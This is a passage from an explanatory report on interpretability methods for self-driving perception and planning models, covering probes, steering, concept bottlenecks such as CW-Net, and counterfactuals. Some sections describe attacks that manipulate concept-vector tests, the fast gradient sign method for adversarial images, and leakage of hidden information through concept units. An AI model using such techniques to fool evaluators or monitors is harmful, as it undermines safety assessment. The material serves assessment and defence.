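Full activations would have taken too much storage, so the team averaged them over all patches of the image. For the spatial and orientation sets, they also tried "region pooling", which averages the activations from the left and right parts of the image separately. For the language model, the probes also received the activation of the last token, the piece of text from which the model computes its next word.

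The probes worked best for presence. By the middle-to-late layers of the vision encoder, they were almost perfect at 5 to 20 metres, though worse at 30 to 50. The language model recovered part of this loss, perhaps because it also receives the question. In Ovis2.5, chance-corrected accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 metres increased by 32% between the language model's first and last layers. Counting followed a similar pattern with lower accuracy. In the same model, accuracy for counting pedestrians at 10 metres rose from 67.6% to 87.8% between layers 12 and 16 of the language model.

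For the truck's blinkers, probes on the averaged encoder activations did hardly better than chance, but within one or two middle layers of the language model, accuracy at short distances jumped from roughly 10% to 90%. Region pooling helps explain this. At 5 metres, it gave about 85% accuracy in Ovis2.5's encoder and 73% in Qwen3-VL's, so the layout of the patches contained the light's position, and the language model turned it into an explicit "left" or "right". This no longer worked from 20 metres on. It was much easier to recover which side of the road a pedestrian walks on, and the language model did so at longer distances too.

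Orientation was the weakest concept. In averaged activations, no layer of any model represented a pedestrian's walking direction well. With region pooling, the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL did represent a bicycle's direction at short range, but the language model mostly failed to pick it up. The specialized training of VST and DriveFusionQA changed these patterns very little, even though DriveFusionQA was built for driving.

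Most of the tests use only 100 images per distance, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is on average 8 to 9 percentage points below the measured accuracy. The main patterns hold despite this uncertainty.

A low probe accuracy is harder to interpret, because averaging activations over the whole image dilutes a distant pedestrian's signal far more than a near one's. At 30 metres the pedestrian's box measures 49 by 92 pixels, about 0.2% of the image. At 5 metres it would cover 36 times that area, or about 8%. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is the main bottleneck at long range, but the averaging may explain some of the decline. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because probes that received the last token's activation, which isn't an average over patches, still did worse at long range.

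A linear probe can also miss a concept that is stored nonlinearly, but this doesn't matter in the final layer. The model computes its word scores from that layer with a single linear map, so anything that isn't linearly available there can't affect the answer.

The images are also synthetic, so the probes might have learned a quirk of CARLA. To check, the team applied them unchanged to real nuScenes images of pedestrians about 5 metres away. Depending on the model, the probes correctly identified whether pedestrians were present in 82% to 98% of 168 images, and how many there were in 62% to 90% of 52 images. This is good evidence that the probes for these two concepts work on real images at close range. The team did not run this check for spatial relations, orientation or longer distances.

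### Right information, wrong answer

Theodoridis and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the models' answers with that of probes trained on the last token's activation in the final layer. The table gives both accuracies in percent, the model's first, for three of the models at the shortest distance. These figures are not corrected for chance, which is 20% for the count and 50% for the rest.

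| Question | Ovis2.5 | InternVL3.5 | DriveFusionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian ahead? | 99.0 / 99.5 | 87.0 / 94.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| How many pedestrians are ahead? | 86.5 / 88.9 | 75.8 / 84.6 | 83.4 / 82.2 |
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | 100.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 99.9 | 50.0 / 89.2 |
| On which side is the pedestrian walking? | 98.0 / 99.8 | 98.0 / 97.9 | 63.0 / 99.0 |
| In which direction is the pedestrian walking? | 50.0 / 64.9 | 53.0 / 63.0 | 50.0 / 66.6 |
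| In which direction is the bicycle moving? | 49.0 / 84.0 | 50.0 / 79.0 | 50.0 / 79.4 |

Theodoridis and colleagues call it a perceptual failure when the probe and the model both do badly, as they do for the pedestrian's walking direction, and a cognitive failure when the probe does well but the model does badly. The clearest cognitive failure is InternVL3.5's on the blinkers, where its final layer separates "left" from "right" almost perfectly but its answers are no better than chance. A better vision encoder might fix a perceptual failure but would not help with the blinkers, where the problem probably lies in how training connects visual information to words.

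The comparison somewhat favours the probes, though, because a probe learns the best boundary from hundreds of labelled examples, while the model has to answer without any. A model that said "left" every time would be 50% accurate, even if its score for "right" rose reliably whenever the right blinker was on. Whether a model shows a cognitive failure can also depend on the prompt. Ovis2.5 answered the blinker question perfectly when the prompt listed the possible answers. When the team left these out and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right" directly, its accuracy on the same images fell to 50%.

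The team trained a small, sparse classifier on the models' word scores to look for causes. In some cases it nearly closed the gap by using tokens close to the possible answers, such as "tw" when the right answer was "Two". Some of the probability that should have gone to the full word may have gone to these variants. In other cases the classifier found nothing useful, so this is at most part of the explanation.

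### Changing the concept inside the model

A gap between probe and answer shows that information can be present without being used. To show that a model does use a concept, researchers intervene on the activations. In activation steering, they add a multiple of the concept vector to the activations of one layer and let the model continue from there:

$$\tilde a = a + \alpha v$$

Theodoridis and colleagues mostly asked the models for a brief description of the image, then steered the language model's activations from one state of the concept to the other, for example from "person" to "no person", and asked again. When the first description had mentioned the original state, steering changed the description as intended in 94% to 100% of cases for presence and 77% to 100% for spatial relations. For the number of pedestrians, steering worked in 74% to 98% of cases in five of the models but in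 only 3 of 38 in DriveFusionQA, even though probes could predict the count well from that model's activations. The count may have little influence on what DriveFusionQA writes, but the model also tended to produce stock sentences about driving slowly forward, so the cause is unclear.

These rates are somewhat generous because the team tried five steering strengths per image and counted a success if any worked. Random vectors of the same length would have been a useful control, though a random vector is unlikely to remove exactly one person from a description. The team also required the rest of the description to stay accurate, but in one published example, removing the person also turned a stop sign into a yield sign, a side effect that could matter as much in a driving system as the intended change.

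Ablation works the other way round. Researchers switch a concept off and see how much the output suffers. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, used it to check a method called L-CRP, which estimates how much each channel of a layer contributed to a particular detection. It starts from the score of one box and passes this "relevance" back through the network. If neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to the total input $z_j$ of neuron $j$, it receives the share

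$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

For example, if two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive relevance of 6 and 2. The method can also produce a heat map for one channel by following only the relevance that flows through it. It treats each channel as a concept, which a person then names by looking at the images in which the channel was most relevant.

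In the ablation test, the team set the most relevant channels to zero one after another and measured how far the output fell. It fell much further when they chose channels by relevance than when they chose the most active ones. For the detector YOLOv5, the best variant of the method scored 2.39 on the team's faithfulness measure, against 1.46 for maximum activation. A channel can be highly active because of another object in the scene and contribute nothing to the detection being explained. As with blacked-out pixels, though, some of the drop may be an artifact of setting channels to zero.

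### Context and background

The heat maps offer a simple way to measure how much a detection depends on the object's surroundings. Dreyer and colleagues define a channel's context score as the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box or mask. To validate the score, they replaced the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. This change correlated with the context score at 0.55 for a segmentation model trained on street scenes from the CityScapes dataset, and at 0.68 to 0.80 for three models trained on everyday photographs.

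One of those models, YOLOv6, used dogs to detect frisbees. When the team painted over the dog in a picture, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. Switching off "person" channels also hurt surfboard detection more than switching off "surfboard" channels hurt person detection, because 97% of surfboards in the training data appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard.

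A 6% drop is modest, and using context isn't always a mistake. A half-hidden shape at a zebra crossing is more likely to be a pedestrian than a similar shape on a motorway. But a model that relies on crossings to detect pedestrians may miss a person on a motorway, so engineers should at least know how strong the dependence is.

Probes can pick up the same habit from their example images. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested this for more than 50 concepts in seven networks. They trained probes that mark a concept's position in the image, cut the objects out of test images, and pasted them onto new backgrounds from ten categories. Then they compared the overlap with the true mask (IoU) on each category with the average over arbitrary backgrounds. Some of the relative changes, in percent, for late layers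 and averaged over the networks:

| Concept | Road | Indoors | Machinery | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | −6.8 | −17.8 | −27.5 | +10.9 |
| bicycle | +0.3 | −10.1 | −35.0 | +10.9 |
| person | −2.3 | −1.7 | −6.9 | +1.1 |
| street sign | −9.7 | −12.9 | −19.7 | +9.5 |
| red fox | −0.9 | −10.0 | −15.4 | +3.5 |
| cow | +0.2 | −19.1 | −17.9 | +8.8 |

Schwalbe and colleagues find the results on roads alarming and cite wild animals as an example. Their numbers support this only weakly, since results on roads fall by 0.9% for the fox and rise slightly for the cow. The larger drops on roads are for cars and street signs, which belong there. Results are poor for nearly every object in cluttered engine rooms, so much of the effect may come from busy textures rather than learned associations between objects and places.

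When the team pasted the training objects onto random backgrounds too, the probes did better on new backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original images. One new background per training image was enough, and using 4, 8 or 32 brought no further gain. Retraining the probes also helps to locate the bias, because a weakness that disappears came from the example images, while one that remains may come from the network's own representation. The study did not test the networks' outputs, so it is still unknown whether these weaknesses lead to detection failures.

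### How stable concept vectors are

The same procedure can produce different concept activation vectors when the random negative examples differ. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) give the example of a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, and confirmed this for images, text, tables and vision-language models. When the vector is computed as a difference of means, its variance is the variance of the random examples' activations, summed over channels and divided by $N$. In a two-channel layer where each channel has variance 1, that is $2/N$, or 0.04 with 50 examples and 0.01 with 200.

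The TCAV score often doesn't stabilize in the same way, as the toy example shows. Suppose 50 of the 100 pedestrian images have a clearly positive derivative, 30 have a clearly negative one, and the other 20 have the gradient $(0, -2)$, perpendicular to the concept vector $(1, 0)$. If sampling noise tilts the vector to $(1, -0.01)$, the derivative for these 20 images is $+0.02$ and the score is 0.7. If it tilts the vector to $(1, 0.01)$, the derivative is $-0.02$ and the score is 0.5. More random examples shrink the tilt but don't remove it, so the 20 derivatives keep changing sign together and the score keeps moving between 0.5 and 0.7.

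Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as possible to get a stable vector, for instance for steering. To get a stable TCAV score, they recommend averaging over many runs with a modest number of examples each, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. Averaging makes the score reproducible, but an average of 0.6 still doesn't show that the concept barely affects the model's output for a fifth of the images. Reporting the sizes of the derivatives would show this.

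Mikriukov and colleagues, who worked on object detectors as well as classifiers, calculate a single stability measure by multiplying the probe's F1 score by the average cosine similarity between vectors from repeated runs. The F1 score measures how well the probe separates the concept from other concepts. A probe with an F1 score of 0.9 whose vectors have an average similarity of 0.5 gets 0.45. Pooling the activations before training made the vectors more stable, but it also destroys positional information. They advise smoothing the gradients when computing derivatives in early layers, where gradients are noisiest.

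More data can't fix every kind of variation. Nicolson and colleagues examined three further properties of concept vectors:

- Vectors for the same concept in different layers generally don't have the same effect on the output, so a result for one layer doesn't carry over to the whole model. They recommend testing several layers.
- A vector can mix concepts. One labelled "striped" may also encode "red" if the two occur together. Comparing the vectors of related concepts helps to reveal this.
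- A vector can depend on position, so that it represents stripes on the right of the image, not stripes in general.

They regard these properties as something to check for, not as reasons to give up on concept vectors. Position dependence can even be useful. For example, an engineer could train separate vectors for pedestrians on the left and right, and test whether the detector's output depends equally on both.

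The choice of example images also leaves room for manipulation. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that the vector can depend strongly on the non-concept images, whose choice is fairly arbitrary, and built a simple attack on this weakness. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes attacks that alter the concept images instead. One of these attacks changed the test's result for stripes from sensitivity in every tested layer to sensitivity in none. Random noise in the concept images also changed the scores, so the problem isn't limited to deliberate attacks. In a safety assessment, a developer who picks both sets of images has considerable influence over the result, even without bad intentions.

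One proposed defence, *Adversarial TCAV* (2020), adds small adversarial changes to the concept and random images before training the probe, and makes the two groups' activations closer to perpendicular. According to Wenkmann and Garreau's summary, this gives more stable vectors. This helps against noise but does not guarantee protection against an attacker who knows about the defence.

Concept scores might help detect attacks on the model's own input. Kim and colleagues altered images so that a network classified them as zebras, and found that the altered images' TCAV scores were distributed differently from those of real zebras. They suggest that such a difference could trigger an alert, but note that it may not be enough for a defence.

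### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who receives a concept-based explanation of a perception model should ask for:

- probe results on recordings from places that are absent from the training data, broken down by distance
- tests on images that differ only in the concept, and on the same objects against other backgrounds, including roads
- the model's own output on the same images, next to the probe's
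- scores for several layers and many random sets of negative examples, with their spread and with random vectors for comparison
- a steering or ablation test on the particular output that the explanation concerns, with random directions as a control
- the concept and non-concept images themselves, and a repeat of the analysis with images that the assessor has chosen

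## Building concepts into the model

A probe sits beside a finished model, so engineers need extra experiments to find out whether the model uses the concept that the probe detects. A concept bottleneck makes that use part of the design. One part of the network, $g$, turns the input $x$ into a short list of concept values $\hat c$, and a second part, $f$, computes the output $\hat y$ from that list alone:

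$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \hat c \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; \hat y$$

If the list of concepts includes "pedestrian on the crossing" and the output is "stop" or "go", the camera image can affect the decision only by changing a value on the list.

### Training the concepts and overwriting them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Every training example needs labels $c_j$ for the concepts as well as the right output $y$, and joint training minimizes the errors in both:

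$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(\hat c), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept}}(\hat c_j, c_j), \qquad \hat c = g(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count in training. With $\lambda = 0$, nothing ties the units to the concepts they are named after. One can also train $g$ and $f$ separately. In sequential training, $g$ learns the concepts, and $f$ then learns from the values that $g$ produces. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and receives the output of $g$ only after both are trained.

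Koh and colleagues tested all three on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. An ordinary network got the species wrong in 17.5% of photographs, the joint bottleneck in 19.9%, and the other two in about 24%. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottlenecks did at least as well as the ordinary network. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how well the listed concepts cover the task.

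A bottleneck also lets people intervene, by overwriting a concept value and letting $f$ compute a new output. Suppose a toy driving model has units for "pedestrian ahead", "red light" and "stopped vehicle ahead", and stops when this score is positive:

$$s = 4\hat c_1 + 3\hat c_2 + 3\hat c_3 - 2$$

A half-hidden pedestrian is at the crossing, but all three units output 0.1, so $s = -1$ and the model drives on. If an engineer sets the first unit to 1, the score becomes 2.6 and the model stops. The error is therefore in $g$, which did not detect the pedestrian, and $f$ gives the right decision once that unit is corrected. If the score had stayed negative, the engineer would have to check $f$ as well.

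In the X-ray study, correcting two concepts per image cut the average grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Unlike a radiologist, a driver has no time to make such corrections, so in a car the technique is mainly useful for finding faults afterwards. It can also give $f$ a combination that never occurred in training, because a real pedestrian might raise the values of several units together, while the engineer raises only one.

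### A new network or a wrapper around an old one

Training a bottleneck from scratch lets the whole network adapt to the concepts, but it requires concept labels for all the training data and throws away a model that may have taken years to tune. The alternative is to freeze a finished network, attach a concept layer to its activations, and train only that layer and whatever comes after it. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) does this by projecting the activations onto concept vectors of the kind described earlier and training a simple classifier on the resulting scores.

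Wrapping requires less training, but the concept layer can only use information that the frozen layers have kept. If they have discarded everything about cyclists, training cannot produce a good "cyclist" unit. The wrapped model also differs from the original because its last stage receives a list of concepts instead of the full activations. An explanation of its decisions therefore applies to the original only to the extent that both models make the same decisions for the same reasons. This limitation doesn't matter if the vehicle uses the wrapped model.

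### Bottlenecks for recorded driving

The first versions for driving worked on recorded video. In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) avoided the labelling problem by using a model trained to match images with text. This model compares each frame with a list of phrases describing driving scenes, and the similarity scores serve as the concept values. A sequence model then uses these scores to predict the steering angle or the gap to the vehicle ahead. The predictions were competitive with those from ordinary visual features. The researchers wanted to use the method to tell whether a driver changed the gap because of something on the road or because their preference had changed.

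The names of these units are only as reliable as the image-text model. Nobody labelled the frames, so a high score for "pedestrian crossing the road" might reflect an empty pedestrian crossing.

Lai, Xue and colleagues (2024) found that the same model also gave unstable explanations, which slight disturbances of the input could change. They set out to fix this in *DRIVE*, seeking stability in both the explanation and the driving output, because either can change without the other. For example, the three highest-scoring concepts for a frame might be "red light", "pedestrian" and "wet road", but become "red light", "parked van" and "bridge" after faint noise is added. Two of the three reasons would then have changed, even if the steering angle stayed the same to within a tenth of a degree. Such explanations would be of little use to a passenger or an investigator. DRIVE made the explanations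 more stable, but a concept unit can be consistently wrong, which stability tests won't reveal.

*Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts a human driver's next manoeuvre from the driver's gaze and video of the road. Its bottleneck consists of explanations for the coming manoeuvre, including 17 for the view of the road. Because the input is video, a unit can represent an event that spans several frames. Transformer versions were more interpretable than convolutional ones. The labels are annotators' judgements of why a driver turned or changed lanes, so a unit that matches them perfectly predicts what an annotator would write, which may differ from the driver's actual reason.

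### The Concept-Wrapper Network

The most thorough test of a bottleneck in driving is the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described it, and a revised version with new studies appeared in Nature on September 2, 2026.

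CW-Net explains a planner, not a perception model. A separate perception system gives the planner a representation of the scene, and the planner scores possible trajectories and picks one. If the perception system misses a pedestrian behind a van, the activation of a pedestrian unit in CW-Net should stay low. This would correctly show that the planner was not taking a pedestrian into account, but not why the perception system missed the pedestrian.

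The team froze the planner's network and inserted a layer of concept units such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". In the main design, these units feed the final stage, which scores the trajectories. A joint loss trains the units to match the concept labels and the wrapped planner to drive well. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team designed the module to mimic the decisions of existing planners and trained it on 130 million labelled scenes. In the car, a display shows the concept values as the planner drives.

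The team measured driving quality on nuPlan, which has a closed-loop simulator, where the planner's choices determine the situation it faces next. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net differed from leading planners by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the bottleneck doesn't ruin the driving, but weaker evidence about rare situations, since a planner could handle a few of them much worse without changing the average by 1%.

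The concept units were less accurate. In the 2024 preprint, they detected a concept in 77% of the cases where it was present, on average (recall), but only 23% of their detections were correct, on average (precision). The reported F1 score was 0.31, which is probably an average of the scores for individual concepts, since the average precision and recall would combine to 0.35.

High precision is difficult to achieve for rare concepts, so this result may be better than it sounds. If a concept is present in 10 of 1,000 scenes, a unit with 77% recall finds about 8 of them. With 23% precision, it raises about 33 alarms in total, so it gives a false alarm in roughly 26 of the 990 scenes without the concept, or 2.6%. A driver watching the display would still see about three false alarms for every correct one. These figures come from the preprint, and the published model may do better, but its supplementary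 results also contain classification errors, as The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* points out.

### Three tests on a track

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track with a safety driver. They used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, which made surprising behaviour more likely.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The team removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Tomov attributes this phantom vehicle to the planner's training data.

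Removing the cone was a direct test that ruled it out as the cause of the stop. The evidence for the phantom vehicle is less direct. The planner was trained on human driving, where the cars that brake to a halt are probably mostly behind other stopped cars, so the unit might partly respond to the braking itself, or to a stretch of road where cars usually stop. Setting the unit to 0 and checking whether the planner drives on would show whether the stop depends on that unit. Finding out what the unit responds to would also require varying the scene and the car's speed.

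The cyclist test is more striking. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the driver took this to mean that the planner had responded to the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" was low, and after noticing this, the driver became more careful. Later analysis proved the driver right. The planner had been choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup braking system had stopped the car each time. (What this means for the safety of the whole system is a matter for a later section.)

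Accounts of this test differ on whether the perception system detected the cyclist. MIT News writes that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", which sounds like a perception failure. The Rundown and Tomov both report that the perception system detected the cyclist, but that the experimental planner wasn't set up to receive cyclists as input.

The planner might have accounted for the cyclist despite the "cyclist" unit's low value, because the units have a recall of 77% and so miss a concept in about a quarter of the cases where it is present. The same low value on every approach makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since errors tend to repeat in similar scenes. Only the follow-up analysis established the cause. The display was valuable because it gave the driver a reason to be careful before then.

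In the third test, which involved parked cars, the concept layer instead ran in parallel with the planner, and its values did not affect the trajectory. The preprint discloses this in a footnote. CW-Net was an ordinary probe with a display in that test, so the result may show that concept displays are useful to drivers, but it can't support the claim that the concepts caused the car's behaviour.

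### Studies with online participants

On a track, a driver also learns from watching the car repeat a manoeuvre, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the display. Online studies allow a cleaner comparison, but they differ between versions of the paper. The 2024 preprint had 120 online participants, while the Nature version has one study with 9 Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed 99 people after attention checks. The second study compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering, which is a sensible control because both groups see something extra.

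People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concept explanations, including during surprising events in the larger study. However, The Rundown notes that a person was driving the car in that study's public-road recordings, which were made in Las Vegas. If participants had to predict the car's movement in these recordings, they were predicting a human's driving, which the concept units did not control. The study would then show that a list of relevant concepts helps people anticipate what happens next in traffic, but a display of concepts from the perception system, with no link to the planner, might have helped as much.

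None of the studies measured crashes or how quickly drivers took over. The Rundown also reports limits from the team's project page: CW-Net is a proof of concept tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a production display would have to avoid distracting drivers.

### What "causally faithful" covers

MIT News quotes Kenny as saying that CW-Net is "causally faithful", which provides "certain guarantees" about its explanations. Part of this follows from the main design. If the scene can reach the final stage only through the concept units, two scenes that produce the same concept values must lead to the same decision. Saliency maps and written rationales offer no comparable guarantee.

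An assessor should check that information about the scene reaches the final stage only through the concepts. The final stage has to distinguish between candidate trajectories, and a single list of concept values for the scene would give them all the same score. So either the network computes the concepts separately for each trajectory, or the final stage also receives a description of the trajectories. In the second case, the description must not contain further information about the scene, or the guarantee weakens.

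The guarantee also covers only the planner's output, so an explanation that is faithful to the planner can still be wrong about why the car acted as it did. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". The company's own cyclist test is a counterexample, because the backup system did the braking and no concept unit was involved.

The bottleneck guarantees that the decision depends on the units' values, but not that the units' names are accurate. The number labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" can determine the decision, but whether it represents a stopped vehicle has to be tested. At 23% precision, it often didn't. This isn't always a defect in the explanation. If the unit is high with no vehicle present and the planner brakes because of it, the display correctly exposes the mistake. A unit that carries information its name doesn't cover is a more serious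 problem.

### Leakage and missing concepts

Researchers call this concept leakage. Concept units usually output probabilities, not a plain yes or no, and the exact value can serve as a hidden code. Suppose the planner would benefit from knowing whether the road is wet, but wetness is not on the list of concepts. Whenever there is a stopped vehicle ahead, the "stopped vehicle" unit would normally read 0.90. Joint training could instead teach it to read 0.95 on a dry road and 0.85 on a wet one. If half the roads are wet, the average concept loss changes from

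$$-\ln 0.90 = 0.1054 \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.85\right) = 0.1069$$

This is an increase of 0.0015. With $\lambda = 1$, the leak lowers the total loss if it reduces the driving loss by more than that. The final stage can recover the code by subtracting 0.90 and multiplying by a large number. A person looking at the display sees a confident "stopped vehicle" in both cases and cannot tell that the unit also encodes the weather.

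Leakage also makes interventions unreliable. An engineer who corrects the vehicle reading on a wet road from 0.85 to 1 means only that a vehicle is certainly present, but the change also signals to the final stage that the road is very dry.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept bottleneck model to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". On other digits, the true concept values carry no information about whether the digit is odd or even, yet the model did clearly better than chance. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found that the models' concept units often didn't rely on the part of the image they were named after.

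The pressure to leak is greatest when the list of concepts is incomplete, and for driving it nearly always is. A planner needs to know whether the vehicle ahead is 12 or 40 metres away, while "approaching stopped vehicle" has only a yes-or-no label. One way to measure the gap is the completeness score of Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), from *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. It compares the accuracy achievable from the concept values alone, $A_c$, with the accuracy of the full model, $A$, and of guessing, $A_0$:

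$$\eta = \frac{A_c - A_0}{A - A_0}$$

Completeness is 0.8 if the full model has 95% accuracy, the concepts alone give 86%, and guessing gives 50%. A high score is ambiguous because leaked information also raises it. The evaluation should therefore measure accuracy with the true concept labels as well as with the units' values. If the labels give only 70%, the extra 16 points come from something other than the named concepts.

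CW-Net's results look suspicious in this light because its units often disagreed with their labels, at least in the preprint, yet the wrapped planner drove almost as well as leading ones. The most likely explanation is that the units carry a good deal of information beyond what their names describe. Another possibility is that the candidate trajectories are already so sensible that choosing among them takes little knowledge of the scene. Rounding every unit to 0 or 1 and rerunning the benchmark would be an easy way to find out. If the driving got much worse, the planner was relying on information lost in the rounding, which yes-or-no concepts would not carry.

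The simplest remedy is to round the values permanently, so that $f$ receives only "yes" or "no". Independent training also helps, because it prevents $f$ from learning a hidden code. Both usually reduce accuracy, as independent training did in the bird study. Even after rounding, systematic errors still pass extra information to $f$. For example, a vehicle unit that outputs "yes" on wet roads, whether or not there is a vehicle, gives $f$ information about the road surface.

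Adding concepts leaves less to gain from leakage, but each one needs labels, and a driver can't use a display with 300 entries. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) instead keeps the concepts strictly yes-or-no, predicts each one with the help of the earlier ones so that the model can represent how they occur together, and adds a separate side channel for everything the list leaves out. This gives up the guarantee that made the bottleneck attractive, that the output depends only on the named concepts, but it puts the unnamed information in a known location. An engineer can blank the side channel and measure how much the decisions change. If a planner stops for pedestrians only while the channel is on, its "pedestrian" unit is not enough to make it stop.

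## Searching for the smallest meaningful change to an image

A concept bottleneck can explain a decision only using concepts that someone listed before training. Counterfactual methods instead search for a changed image, so they don't need such a list or any change to the model.

### The objective

For a model $f$, an original image $x$ and a desired output $y'$, the search looks for the image $x'$ that minimizes

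$$L(x') = L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(x'), y'\big) + \lambda\, D(x', x)$$

The first term measures how far the model's output is from $y'$, and the second measures how far the new image is from the original. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

Imagine a model with only two inputs: $a$, how close the car ahead is, and $b$, how bright its brake lights are. It outputs "stop" if the score $2a + b - 4$ is positive and "go" otherwise. The scene $(3, 1)$ has a score of 3, so the model outputs "stop". The shortest straight line to the boundary, where the score is 0, runs directly against the weights $(2, 1)$:

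$$-\frac{3}{2^2 + 1^2}\,(2, 1) = (-1.2, -0.6)$$

This change has a length of about 1.34 and alters both inputs. Its L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, is 1.8. Lowering only $a$ by 1.5 also reaches the boundary, with a smaller L1 distance of 1.5. (Lowering only $b$ would require a change of 3.) Minimizing the L1 distance therefore gives the sparsest explanation, that the model would have output "go" if the car had been further away.

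Which change is smallest also depends on the units. Measuring closeness in units a third as large would reduce its weight from 2 to 2/3, and the L1 search would then dim the brake lights instead.

The result also depends on $\lambda$. With the L1 distance and the common loss $\ln(1+e^{s})$ for a score $s$, a weight of 1 takes the search exactly to the boundary. At 0.5, the search overshoots, lowering $a$ by 2.05 and the score to about −1.1. At 2, the best solution is to change nothing, because any change would increase the distance penalty more than it reduced the loss. Researchers therefore usually try several weights.

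### Why the same search on pixels gives adversarial examples

Now suppose the input is an image of 100,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Each pixel has a weight of 0.01 in the score, positive for some pixels and negative for others, and the score is again 3. Shifting every pixel by 0.003 in the direction that lowers the score is enough to cancel it:

$$100{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.003 = 3$$

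One brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, so nobody could see this change. The result is an adversarial example, an input with a change that people can't see but that alters the model's output.

The distance term doesn't prevent this. Turning 300 white pixels with positive weights black, which might be enough to put out a brake light, would cancel the score as well. But that edit has a straight-line length of 17.3, against 0.95 for the invisible one, so the search strongly prefers the invisible change. The L1 distance is 300 for both. Real networks aren't linear, but over such tiny changes they often behave almost as if they were. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, exploits this by moving every pixel by the same small amount $\eta$ in whichever direction helps:

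$$x' = x - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{pred}}(f(x), y')\big)$$

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks are formally equivalent but differ in semantics, or what the counterfactual statement means. "If the brake lights had been off, the model would have output 'go'" is informative because people know what brake lights are and can apply the statement to other scenes. A statement that begins "If these 100,000 pixels had each been 0.003 lighter or darker" may be just as true, but people can't use it. Browne and Swift conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

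*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a more technical account, in which a good counterfactual changes the output (validity), stays close to the original (proximity) and, as an added requirement, remains realistic (plausibility). By this account, an adversarial example has the first two properties but lacks the third, because it exploits fragile statistical patterns and lies outside the distribution of natural images. The plausibility requirement is useful because one can train a model of that distribution. It is less convincing as part of a definition, since an adversarial image looks as realistic as the original. The change lacks meaning, which fits Browne and Swift's account better.

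An adversarial example is also a faithful finding, because the model really does respond to the altered pixels. An engineer worried about attacks needs to know this. Methods that rule out such changes show only which realistic changes would alter the output.

There are several ways to rule out meaningless changes. One is to search a dataset for a real image with the desired output. The result is always realistic, but the dataset limits how close it can be to the original, and two streets usually differ in dozens of ways. Another is to train the classifier to resist attacks, so that attacks on it produce visible, meaningful changes. However, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie note in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) that such training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. It also produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. Most work on driving scenes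 therefore leaves the model unchanged and restricts the search with a generator, which produces realistic images from a compact list of numbers called a latent code.

### Searching a generator's latent space

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a generator $G$ on driving images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator turns codes into images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. Training pits the two against each other until the generated images look real.
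2. Invert the original image, which means finding the code $z_q$ for which $G(z_q)$ reproduces it as closely as possible.
3. Optimize the code. Starting from $z_q$, adjust $z$ step by step to minimize
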